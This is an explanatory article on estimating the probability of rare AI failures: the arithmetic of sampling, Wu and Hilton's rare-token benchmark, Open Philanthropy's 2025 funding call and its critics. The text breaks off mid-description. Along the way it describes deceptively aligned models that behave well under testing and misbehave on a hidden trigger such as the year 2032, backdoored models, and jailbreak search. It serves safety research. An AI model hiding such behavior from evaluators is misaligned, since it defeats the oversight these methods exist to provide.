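# White-box estimation of rare AI misbehavior as a funded research target

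## Why sampling misses very rare failures

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how likely a machine learning model is to produce a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to appear in random testing. Most research on it comes from AI safety, where the concern is harmful outputs such as instructions for making a poison or an engineering plan that would get people killed. The usual way to measure how often a system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well for a failure that happens once in a hundred runs but gives almost no information about one that happens once in a billion. A failure that rare can still occur every day in a popular product, or become common when the conditions the system operates in change. In 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked researchers to estimate such probabilities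 from a model's internal workings instead of its behavior.

### Stating the problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a formal statement that others have since adopted. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit behind much of the theory in this area. Their statement starts from a model M, which takes an input x and returns an output M(x). For a language model the input is a prompt and the output is text. An input distribution D is the formally specified source that supplies the test inputs, for instance a random draw from a fixed list of prompts, or a second model that writes new ones. Last comes a yes-or-no property C, a function that returns 1 if the output is of the bad kind and 0 if it is not. The quantity to estimate is

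p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an AI engineering assistant as its running example. The input x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C is a "catastrophe detector" that returns 1 when the action would cause large-scale harm. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world even once. This includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

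Building a good C is a separate, hard problem. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system inspect the stronger one's suggestions, and ARC concedes that a strong enough model might find harmful actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognizing. Low probability estimation takes C as given and aims only to estimate p, which is defined only relative to D. The same model could have a p of zero on questions about gardening and a p of one in ten on prompts from a determined attacker.

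### The arithmetic of counting

Naive sampling, or Monte Carlo, means drawing N inputs from D, running the model on each, and reporting the fraction that fail. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁹ and the tester can run the model only a million times. The expected number of failures is 0.001. In about 999 of every 1,000 such tests, the tester sees no failures and reports an estimate of zero. In the other, the tester sees one failure and reports an estimate of one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. The estimates average to the true probability, but each one is far from it.

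A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million runs without a failure, the tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below three in a million. The true rate in the example is 3,000 times lower than that limit. The tester cannot distinguish this model from one that never fails, or from one that fails a hundred times as often, which would still complete a million runs without a failure about 90% of the time.

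Getting an actual estimate, as opposed to a ceiling, costs far more. Engineers met this difficulty long before AI researchers did, in working out how likely a bridge is to collapse in an earthquake, and Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, set out the standard calculation. Each run yields a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the fraction of failures over N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Take the square root and divide by p, and the typical error relative to the true value comes out at about 1/√(Np). To hold the relative error to δ, then, the tester needs

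N = 1/(pδ²).

With p = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.1, a 10% error, N is 10¹¹, or a hundred billion runs. This accuracy requires about a hundred observed failures, because a count that averages a hundred typically varies by about ten.

| Runs | Expected failures if p = 10⁻⁹ | Chance of seeing none | 95% ceiling on p if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 99.9% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 37% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
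| 3 × 10⁹ | 3 | 5% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10¹¹ | 100 | practically nil | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Beck and Zuev consider it the main strength of sampling that its accuracy depends only on the number of samples N and the failure probability p, however many dimensions the input has and however irregular the set of failing inputs. The problem is the amount of computation it needs. In a talk titled *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used a billion forward passes as an example of a testing budget. A forward pass is one computation of the model's output from its input, and a language model needs roughly one for every word or piece of a word it writes. A hundred billion full replies would therefore take many thousands of times that budget.

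*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as the range where naive sampling is infeasible. At 10⁻⁵, feasibility depends on the compute budget, because the formula requires ten million runs, which is practical on a very small model but difficult on a large one. Some sampling methods are more efficient. Importance sampling, for example, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change.

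### One failure a day

A one-in-a-billion failure matters because people use deployed models far more than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical safety evaluations at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed use at billions of queries a day. A billion queries a day is a realistic scale for a single company, since OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At that volume, a failure with p = 10⁻⁹ happens about once a day on average, or around 365 times a year, even though the model would almost certainly pass a million-query test.

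How much this matters depends on the failure. One bad recipe a day does little harm, but one working set of instructions for a nerve agent is far more serious. If a behavior is unacceptable even once, finding no failures in a test of any affordable size doesn't give the developer enough assurance.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Two models with the same failure probability p can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a billion and never on any other, while another fails on any given prompt with probability one in a billion. If each query is a fresh draw from D, both have p = 10⁻⁹ and average one failure a day at a billion queries a day. But anyone who finds the prompt that triggers the first model can reuse it at will or publish it, whereas the second model has no such prompt.

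A failure can be rare across outputs because chatbots usually pick each word at random, in proportion to probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures a single answer per request misses. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models, with no tricks added to get around the models' safety training. They collected one answer per request with the model always choosing its most probable next word, then drew 10,000 random answers per request. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single try, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

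These figures depend on an automated judge, itself a language model, that marks each answer as harmful or not. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make some 63% of requests appear to have received at least one harmful answer. Olmo's low total suggests that the judge usually makes fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but when the rates being measured are this small, the judge needs to be checked as carefully as the model.

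Jones and colleagues measure the two kinds of risk separately. Both measures start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one random answer to it shows the behavior. "Behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it captures queries that reliably trigger the behavior. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up.

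A failure can be rare because an ordinary prompt triggers it only occasionally, or because the prompt that always triggers it is rare. Asking the same question 10,000 times is a decent way to find the first kind, but a hopeless way to find the one prompt in a billion that always causes a failure. In theory the two kinds are equivalent. As Hilton pointed out in answer to a question at his talk, one can treat the model's random choices as extra random bits attached to the input, which makes the model a fixed function whose failures all lie in its inputs. Wu and Hilton had their models always choose the most probable output, so in their setting every rare failure comes from a rare input.

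### When the inputs change

Heavy use is one reason to care about tiny probabilities. Hilton's main motivation for the work was distribution shift, a change between the inputs a model was tested on and those it later receives. Suppose the inputs that trigger a failure make up a billionth of the test distribution and, some years later, a hundredth of what users send. The failure rate has risen ten-million-fold even though the model is the same. Jones and colleagues distinguish this from scale, because a test can miss a failure simply because it is too small, even when its inputs are representative. Attackers can cause a shift by searching for prompts that get past a model's training. Failures can also appear without an attacker, when a model has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

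Hilton's example is a model that works out the current year each time it receives an input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want if the year is before 2032, but does something completely different if the year is 2032. A developer testing it on ordinary inputs in 2026 would see only the intended behavior, however many samples they took. In 2032, ordinary inputs would trigger the failure constantly.

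The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines a deceptively aligned system as a malign system that pretends to be benign. It behaves well in training and testing so that it can act on other aims later. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* treats deceptive alignment as a special case of distribution shift, in which the model itself looks for the shift. In an ordinary shift, the test set lacks the troublesome inputs because of bad luck or oversight, whereas a deceptively aligned model picks out precisely the inputs that testers could not produce to misbehave on.

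A tester could try to trigger the failure by faking the year 2032, but this is difficult. If the tester only changes the dates on newspaper articles, a capable model may detect that other details do not fit, such as a president who was unlikely to win by the model's estimate. Hilton suggests randomizing the details the tester cannot predict, including the president's name, instead of looking for one convincing fake. Almost every article would still look wrong to the model, but if the distribution were wide enough, a few would look right. The failure would then have a nonzero probability, though one far too small to find by sampling. An estimator that could detect this probability would reveal the failure without anyone writing the article that triggers it. The estimate need not be accurate. ARC's researchers argue that a benign model would hardly ever carry out something as complicated as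 a catastrophic plan by accident, so it would be enough to detect that the model would do so under some conditions.

One member of Hilton's audience asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of what happens on an adversarial one. Another asked how anybody would find a distribution that contains the triggers. Hilton answered that adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains on them, also requires someone to imagine plausible situations, but added that this might not be a very good answer. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty. Low probability estimation makes the tester's job easier by requiring only a distribution that contains a bad input, rather than the input itself. If a model misbehaves only after an event that the testers never thought to include, even a perfect estimate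 of p on their distribution will miss it, as ARC acknowledges.

### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest example is naive sampling, which anyone with access to a chatbot can do. A white-box method uses the model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers the network computes while turning an input into an output), or its gradients (how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). Hilton called the boundary "a little bit arbitrary" and counts some methods that use gradients to search for failing inputs as black-box, because people usually call ordinary training black-box even though it uses gradients. Under the definition above, those methods would be white-box.

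Searching over inputs cannot realistically find some failures. For example, a model could misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with a hundred zeros. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of bits and is designed to be quick to compute and extremely slow to reverse, so no tester could expect to find such an input. But someone who read the rule inside the model could treat the hash as random and calculate that about one input in 2¹⁰⁰ triggers the misbehavior.

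Real networks do not come with readable rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by studying how a network's weights and activations produce its outputs. If they could find the branch that checks for 2032, a developer could estimate how often it would fire and could also remove it.

In Hilton's sketch of an estimate, an analyst finds three neurons, one that responds to the president's name and two that respond to other details of the article, and sees from the network's structure that the model turns harmful if all three fire at once. Suppose each fires on one test input in a thousand. In a million samples, each would fire about a thousand times, enough to measure its rate, but all three would probably never fire together. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹, which is valid only if the neurons fire independently. They might do so on articles with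 randomized details, but on a genuine newspaper from 2032 all three would fire together.

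## The 2025 funding call and its reasoning

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, which the funder expected to spend over five months. One of its 21 research areas was "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior". Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to make this kind of estimation work on language models.

Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organization. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The main deadline was April 15, 2025, but the funder kept considering full proposals into August and September, and it said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough. It set no budget for individual areas. An even split of $40 million would have given each area about $1.9 million, a large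 sum for a field this small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten researchers work full-time on the theory behind ARC's white-box methods.

### Trust without full understanding

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the program as a whole. First, AI agents might do most knowledge work within a few years, and might accidentally acquire goals that conflict with those of their developers. Second, AI will probably surpass human abilities, while most techniques for keeping early systems safe rely on the system being unable to outwit the people who check it. A capable enough model could deceive the human raters whose scores train it, or behave well only during testing. Open Philanthropy argued that people would need a reliable way to predict how such a system will act in new settings before they could trust it.

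The funder grouped white-box estimation with one other area, the theoretical study of why neural networks generalize as they do, under the title "Trust from first principles". It argued that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories of how they work, not because of trial and error. This slightly overstates the role of theory, since engineers also test valves and engines until they break. But the comparison fits Hilton's three neurons quite well. Engineers can measure how often a single part fails, because single parts fail fairly often, and they rely on theory for the chance that several fail together.

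The stated aim of this group was to gain the safety benefits of interpretability without anyone having to understand every detail of a particular model. This is less ambitious than the usual goal of mechanistic interpretability. For example, a developer could refuse to release a model because its estimated chance of catastrophe was too high, without knowing what any given neuron does.

Open Philanthropy's two documents differ on how strongly the funder favored white-box estimation. The main call marks its favorite research areas with a star, and white-box estimation is one of the eight starred areas. In the longer guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025) (short for "technical AI safety request for proposals"), the heading has no star, but the text below it calls the topic a favorite "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds". The funder was probably more eager to hear from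 theorists than from other researchers.

### What the funder wanted in a proposal

The guide repeats Wu and Hilton's definition of the problem and invites follow-up work, including new methods for their benchmark. Open Philanthropy listed three "nice-to-have" criteria for this area and set no eligibility rules.

The 2025 call preferred settings in which brute-force sampling can establish the true probability of a failure, so that researchers can check estimates from methods that use less compute against it. In practice this means small models, or failures that are only moderately rare.

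The funder was most excited about improving activation extrapolation, which means fitting a probability distribution to a model's internal values, or to its logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next word), and using its tail to estimate the chance of the rare event. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when one internal number exceeds 6. A researcher runs the model on 10,000 ordinary inputs and finds that the number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest value is about 4, so the model never misbehaves in these runs. But about a billionth of the bell curve's area lies above 6, so the researcher can report a probability of 10⁻⁹ without having seen any misbehavior. Real models have thousands of internal values, and the curves are less tidy. The funder hoped that interpretability research would help by showing what the distribution of activations really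 looks like, and it suggested working on models that interpretability researchers had already studied.

Open Philanthropy was also interested, "though to a lesser degree", in how much importance sampling could be improved. Importance sampling was the baseline that activation extrapolation had to beat. The funder pointed to several techniques from the wider literature. In multi-level splitting, a researcher keeps the inputs that bring the model closest to failing, varies them at random, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. If a tenth of the inputs survive each of nine stages, the estimated probability of failure is 10⁻⁹, even though each stage involves only a one-in-ten event. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo applies a related idea to text by generating many replies at once and focusing on the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end badly. Another technique adds noise to a model's activations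 to make rare behavior more common.

The funder prefers activation extrapolation mostly because, unlike the sampling methods, it can produce a nonzero estimate without first reaching a real failure.

### The same target, with a stricter rule

The guide mentions low probability estimation again as a suggested project in the starred area "Applications of white-box techniques", which covered practical uses of partial knowledge of a model's internals, such as steering its behavior, finding inputs that break it, or removing dangerous knowledge. One suggestion was to use activation extrapolation to get "more accurate bounds for low-probability estimation". "Bounds" is too strong a term, because the true probability cannot exceed an upper bound, while a fitted tail gives only a best guess that may be far too low.

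To be eligible in this area, applicants had to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for their task. Under the other heading, a theorist could propose a new estimator without promising that it would compete with other methods.

Open Philanthropy insisted on this because, in its view, interpretability had produced few real-world applications and had rarely outperformed black-box methods. The guide gives the example of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Researchers had used these features to make a model less biased, but this worked no better than writing a better prompt. Open Philanthropy also expected current interpretability techniques to fall short of many of the goals on its list because they do not describe models faithfully enough, and it was willing to fund research into why they fail.

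To illustrate the rule, the guide cited Wu and Hilton, who found that importance sampling outperformed activation extrapolation. Like Hilton, the guide calls importance sampling black-box even when it uses gradients. The result is therefore weaker evidence against looking inside models than it sounds, because it shows that using a model's internals to search for failing inputs worked better than extrapolating from its activations.

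### Why back the method that lost

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its call for more research that the approach it favored had been outperformed in its first serious test. Its argument for continuing starts with the danger of distribution shift. The space of inputs is too big to search exhaustively, and Open Philanthropy thought that even gradient-based search might miss the worst inputs.

In 2025 this was a forecast about future models. Search was finding plenty of failures in models at the time, and the funder's section on jailbreaks cites several teams that had induced AI agents to pursue goals their developers had tried to prevent. The forecast is plausible because developers respond to failures with adversarial training. If the training works, the remaining failures are the ones search is bad at finding.

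The funder next suggested that it "may" be possible to estimate how likely a failure is from a model's internals, even when nobody can produce an example. For details, it recommended two essays by Alignment Research Center (ARC) researchers, Gabriel Wu and Mark Xu. Xu's essay applies the reasoning about Hilton's three neurons to 20 features, each active on one input in a hundred, that cause a catastrophe when all are active together. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A search would not find such an input by luck, and sampling could not confirm the estimate.

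Wu's essay adds that estimating a failure's probability could help developers fix models as well as measure them, because they can train a model to lower the estimate. The Alignment Research Center points out that doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training. Activation extrapolation has no counterpart among methods for attacking models. If it worked, it would give developers a new way to remove rare failures, including those that adversarial training cannot reach.

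The last part of the argument is that progress would be easy to score, because a probability has a correct value. Interpretability researchers have long disagreed about what counts as success, and Open Philanthropy complained elsewhere in the guide about the lack of agreed standards of evidence. Xu's essay contrasts estimation with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, where the target is an informal idea that is hard to define exactly. Hilton recommended the estimation problem to interpretability researchers on similar grounds, as a test with a real safety application.

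Together, these are decent reasons to fund research on the question but much weaker reasons to expect success. Each step is uncertain, and the only experiment the funder cited on the central comparison had an unfavorable result. Xu also concedes in the essay that ARC's experiments had not surpassed the importance sampling baselines.

### Rare and hard to find are different things

The funder still thought activation extrapolation might work for behaviors that are "too rare (or have too complex preconditions)" for importance sampling to find. It grouped rarity and complex preconditions together, but they call for different tests.

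A failure can be extremely rare and still easy to find. If a model fails only when 30 particular words appear in the right places, random text will almost never trigger the failure. But if each correct word moves the output a little closer to failure, a search that follows gradients will find it quickly. Importance sampling does well in such cases, however rare the event is.

Guided search can fail even when a failure is only moderately rare. If the model in the earlier hash example misbehaved when the hash of its input began with 20 zero bits instead of a hundred, the probability would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A hundred million runs would produce around 95 failures, enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%. But guided search would do no better than random sampling, because a near miss gives no hint about which input to try next. A search of 100,000 runs would have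 about a 9% chance of finding even one failure. An estimator that recognized the hash inside the model could still give the right probability at once.

Researchers can test the part of the funder's hope that concerns complexity by using failures common enough to check by brute force. The example is artificial, and whether trained models contain anything this hard to search for is an open question. Still, it tests white-box methods more fairly than a benchmark of failures that gradients can find.

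### Checking an estimate that nobody can sample

The part about rarity is harder to test. Researchers can check an estimate against brute-force sampling only when the behavior is common enough to show up in the samples, but people need the estimates for behaviors that are too rare for that.

Confirming an estimate to within 10% takes 100/p runs, by the formula 1/(pδ²). Hilton's team used a billion runs to establish the true probabilities in ARC's experiment, which is enough to meet that standard for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷. This was feasible because their models had only around a million parameters. For a commercial chatbot with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, checking an estimate to the same standard would take a hundred days of replies at a billion queries a day, and would involve a hundred real failures.

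Limiting the number of runs a method may use is a partial way to test its estimates of rare events, because rarity matters only relative to that number. A method that gets 100,000 runs has almost no chance of seeing an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹². If its estimate for the 10⁻⁸ event is correct, it did not get there by counting, and the researcher, who can use many more runs, can check the estimate by brute force. The funder's wish for brute-force checks is reasonable in this sense, and a method that fails such a check probably deserves no trust at lower probabilities.

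Passing the test is weaker evidence, because rarer failures may have a different cause. For example, the model with the bell curve and a threshold of 6 could also contain a separate branch that switches on for one input in a million and always causes the failure. The true probability would then be about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the estimate. There is a 99% chance that the branch never switches on in 10,000 ordinary runs, and in that case the activations look exactly as they would without it. A method that had given accurate estimates for a hundred models without such a branch would then give no warning about this one.

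Open Philanthropy came close to making this objection itself. In a section on latent adversarial training, which looks for harmful behavior by perturbing a model's activations directly, it wrote that some inputs may produce activations far from any in the training data, and that this may be particularly likely for inputs that cause "rare egregious behavior". It asked for better statistical models of activations. These would help with a badly fitted tail, but not with a branch that leaves no trace in ordinary activations, because any evidence of that branch would be in the weights.

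Another way to get a known answer is to plant the failure. If researchers train a model to misbehave only when it sees one particular string of ten digits, the probability of misbehavior on a random ten-digit string is 10⁻¹⁰, which they know without running the model. Open Philanthropy also starred research on such backdoored models, as a kind of challenge trial for safety methods, but did not suggest using them to test probability estimates. A network may represent planted failures differently from those that arise on their own, so a method that works on one kind may not work on the other.

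### Numbers that depend on the world

An estimator that analyzes a model perfectly may still give the wrong probability, because the probability depends partly on facts outside the model. David Matolcsi, who spent a year working on ARC's theoretical agenda, made this case in a 2025 post also titled *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 samples. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write, and an estimator working from the weights can find it only if the model has learned the correlation.

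According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimator does not need to know more than the model does. A scheming model waiting for a signal must have some idea of how likely the signal is, and an estimator that knew as much would be good enough. Matolcsi calls this reasonable but thinks it gives up the method's more ordinary use, which is estimating how often users will set off some strange outburst. A model usually has no idea how often that will happen, so an estimator that knows only what the model knows cannot estimate it either. After a year at ARC, he also could not work out exactly what "knowing as much as the model" means.

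He was more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to push down in training, which is close to what Wu's essay proposes. For that use, it matters less whether the number is a true probability. But training readily exploits flaws in whatever it optimizes, so it might lower a faulty estimate without removing the behavior. The estimator therefore has to be reliable for this purpose too.

Matolcsi's main doubt was whether this kind of estimation can work on something like a real chatbot. For example, if someone sends ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary, there is some tiny chance that the reply runs to at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A reply could get there by very many unlikely routes, and Matolcsi could not see how anyone would add up their probabilities. By contrast, the rare event in the benchmark that the funder invited applicants to work on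 is a single word. His intuition is not a proof, but the burden of proof falls on the method's supporters, and he described ARC's experiment as a negative result for the methods it was meant to support.

### Where the money went

No grant made under this heading has been found. Open Philanthropy's database may well contain one whose title does not mention the topic, and it is unclear how much of the $40 million, if any, went to white-box estimation.

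ARC would have been an obvious recipient. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed two general-support grants to it, one of $265,000 and one of $1.25 million. The larger dates from November 2022, more than two years before the call. ARC also used to house an evaluations team that later split off as METR, so it's unclear from the grant titles how much of the money paid for theory.

By August 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had awarded $160 million for rigorous alignment research to Resolution, an organization previously called Sequent. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing power. The total is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. Resolution intends to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work, and one of its arguments is that theory offers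 more sources of ground truth than experiments aimed at improving a metric. That argument is relevant to the checking problem, because a proof about a network can be right or wrong even about failures too rare to appear in any sample. The announcement doesn't mention rare-event estimation, so it shows that the funder still favors theory, but not that it is still interested in this target.

### Other funders with the same target

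Open Philanthropy advised applicants to look at a program run by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research, but the program was a poor fit for work on estimating rare misbehavior. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft agenda from that September, includes the question of which probability measures could give "quantifiable levels of assurance" about an AI system, but it does not name rare failures as a topic. It also excludes research on catastrophic risk, including chemical and biological weapons, and research on new methods for making models safer. An applicant who wanted to estimate the chance that a model gives out a nerve agent recipe would have had to choose a less severe failure.

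Schmidt Sciences' next agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), is much closer to this topic. One of its questions is whether researchers can estimate the probability of serious but rare failures, including some that "may never appear in finite evaluation sets". The agenda states no preference for white-box methods, so a project that forecasts rare failures from a model's observed behavior would qualify equally well. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million, with proposals due on May 17, 2026 and decisions promised for that summer. No award on this topic is known from this call either.

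The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, includes low-probability estimation in the research agenda for its funding program, the Alignment Project. *Probabilistic Methods*, one part of that agenda, lists it as a way to detect dangers too rare to observe directly and groups it with Bayesian methods for building AI systems that keep track of their own uncertainty. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and UK AISI announced 60 grantees and £27 million in funding, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. It is unclear whether any of the 60 grantees works on rare failures. A public contest in 2026 also awarded prize money for white-box estimation.

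## The first experiment on language models

The experiment that Open Philanthropy cited was the field's first benchmark. Wu and Hilton released it in October 2024, and ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted it as a spotlight paper in 2025. They compared four ways of estimating the probability of a rare output, using language models small enough to measure the true probability by brute-force sampling. Two of the methods search for inputs that cause the output. The other two instead extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The search methods performed better, though in 2026 other researchers found that this result depended heavily on how the estimates were scored.

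### A rare word in place of a catastrophe

The "failure" in the experiment was a harmless event, a language model picking a particular token. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton had the model always pick the token with the highest logit. They then chose a target token t, such as "tree" in Hilton's example, and tried to estimate the probability that the model would pick it on a random input, Pr[M(x) = t] with x drawn from D.

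The three models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represented each position in a text as a list of 512 numbers. Hilton's figure of about a million parameters must exclude the matrix that turns the last list of 512 numbers into logits, which alone has about 25 million entries.

The researchers wrote eight input distributions, all of which draw each token independently of the others. An input from the "english" distribution is therefore a string of unrelated words.

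| Distribution | Length in tokens | What the inputs look like |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | random hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | capitalized words and word pieces run together, as in Python variable names |
| colon | 34 | tokens from Python code, always ending in a colon |
| if | 34 | tokens from Python code, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
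| english | 26 | English words in random order |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word pieces in random order |
| icl | 29 | a list such as "A for American R for Return", ending in a random letter and "for" |

The researchers developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the other four only after settling the details. The results looked much the same on both halves.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs from each distribution, about 4.3 billion (Hilton's "billion" was rounded), and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, naive sampling has about a 48% chance of seeing a token of probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and about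 a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing one of probability 10⁻⁹.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has r = 1 and a loss of zero. The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. They liked this loss because it depends only on the ratio, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can't improve the expected score by reporting anything other than their best estimate.

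An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero, so the researchers passed every estimate x through the formula axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss against the true probabilities, separately for each method and distribution, and left each token out of the fit used to score it. The adjustment turns an estimate of zero into b, which is a sensible default guess. It also makes naive sampling equivalent to giving the same best guess for every token.

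### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling estimates a probability under one distribution by drawing from another. Write D(x) for the probability of an input under the original distribution and Q(x) for its probability under a distribution that the tester designs. Then

Pr[M(x) = t] under D = the average, over x drawn from Q, of (D(x)/Q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t],

where 1[M(x) = t] is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 if it doesn't. If Q makes some failing input a thousand times more common, the ratio D(x)/Q(x) makes each appearance count a thousand times less.

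Suppose the inputs are strings of six random digits and a model misbehaves only on 777777, so the true probability is 10⁻⁶. The tester doesn't know this but has noticed that sevens push the model toward misbehaving. She draws each digit from a new distribution that gives a 7 half the time and each other digit one time in 18. Now 777777 appears about once in 64 draws, and each appearance counts for 64 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1. In 640 draws she can expect ten hits, which gives an estimate of 10 × 64 × 10⁻⁶ / 640 = 10⁻⁶. Naive sampling would need about ten million draws to get ten hits.

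The method can go badly wrong if Q gives too little probability to some of the failures. Suppose the model also misbehaves on 333333, so the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under Q, that string comes up once in 34 million draws, less often than under the original distribution. Nearly every test of 640 draws will not include it, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About one test in 53,000 will include it, that draw will get a weight of 34, and the estimate will be around 5%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over a very large number of tests would be right, but a tester normally runs only one.

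Hilton said the ideal is to make all failing inputs more common by the same factor. He contrasted this with adversarial training, which usually focuses on one adversary who finds bad inputs in a particular way. An estimator has to cover the failures broadly, including those an attacker would ignore.

### Two searches

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token at each position, much as in the digits example. The gradient roughly estimates how much the target's logit would rise if a given token were placed at a given position. ITGIS averages this estimate over a batch of inputs to get a score s for the token, then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where T is a temperature setting. At T = 1, a token with a score of 2 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to a token with a score of 0.

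ITGIS computes its scores from sampled inputs and also uses the scores to choose which inputs to sample, so it alternates between the two steps. It draws a batch, updates the scores as a running average that favors recent batches, and draws the next batch from the updated distribution. The final estimate is the mean of the importance sampling estimates from all the batches.

ITGIS scores tokens one at a time, so it misses the effects of token combinations. If the target token is the model's top output only when the last two input tokens match, no token should score higher than any other, and the scores don't help the search find those inputs.

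Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. It makes Q(x) proportional to D(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. Sampling from Q directly is infeasible because computing the exact probabilities would require a sum over every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the sum by taking a random walk that, in the long run, visits inputs with the frequencies given by Q. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token that looks likely to raise the target's logit, and accepts or rejects the swap with a probability that keeps those frequencies correct. MHIS discards the early part of the walk, estimates the sum from the remaining samples, and reweights them.

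Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that finds strings that jailbreak chatbots. They point out that any automated method for finding bad inputs can become an estimator in this way, as long as you can calculate the ratio D(x)/Q(x) for the inputs it produces.

### Two extrapolations

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two activation extrapolation methods. For each input, it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, which is zero if the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve and calculates how much of the curve lies at zero or above. If the gaps average −12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier bell-curve example, and the estimate is again about 10⁻⁹. In practice, the researchers used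 a slightly different formula with four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the benchmark's own answers.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) drops the bell curve. It works as follows:

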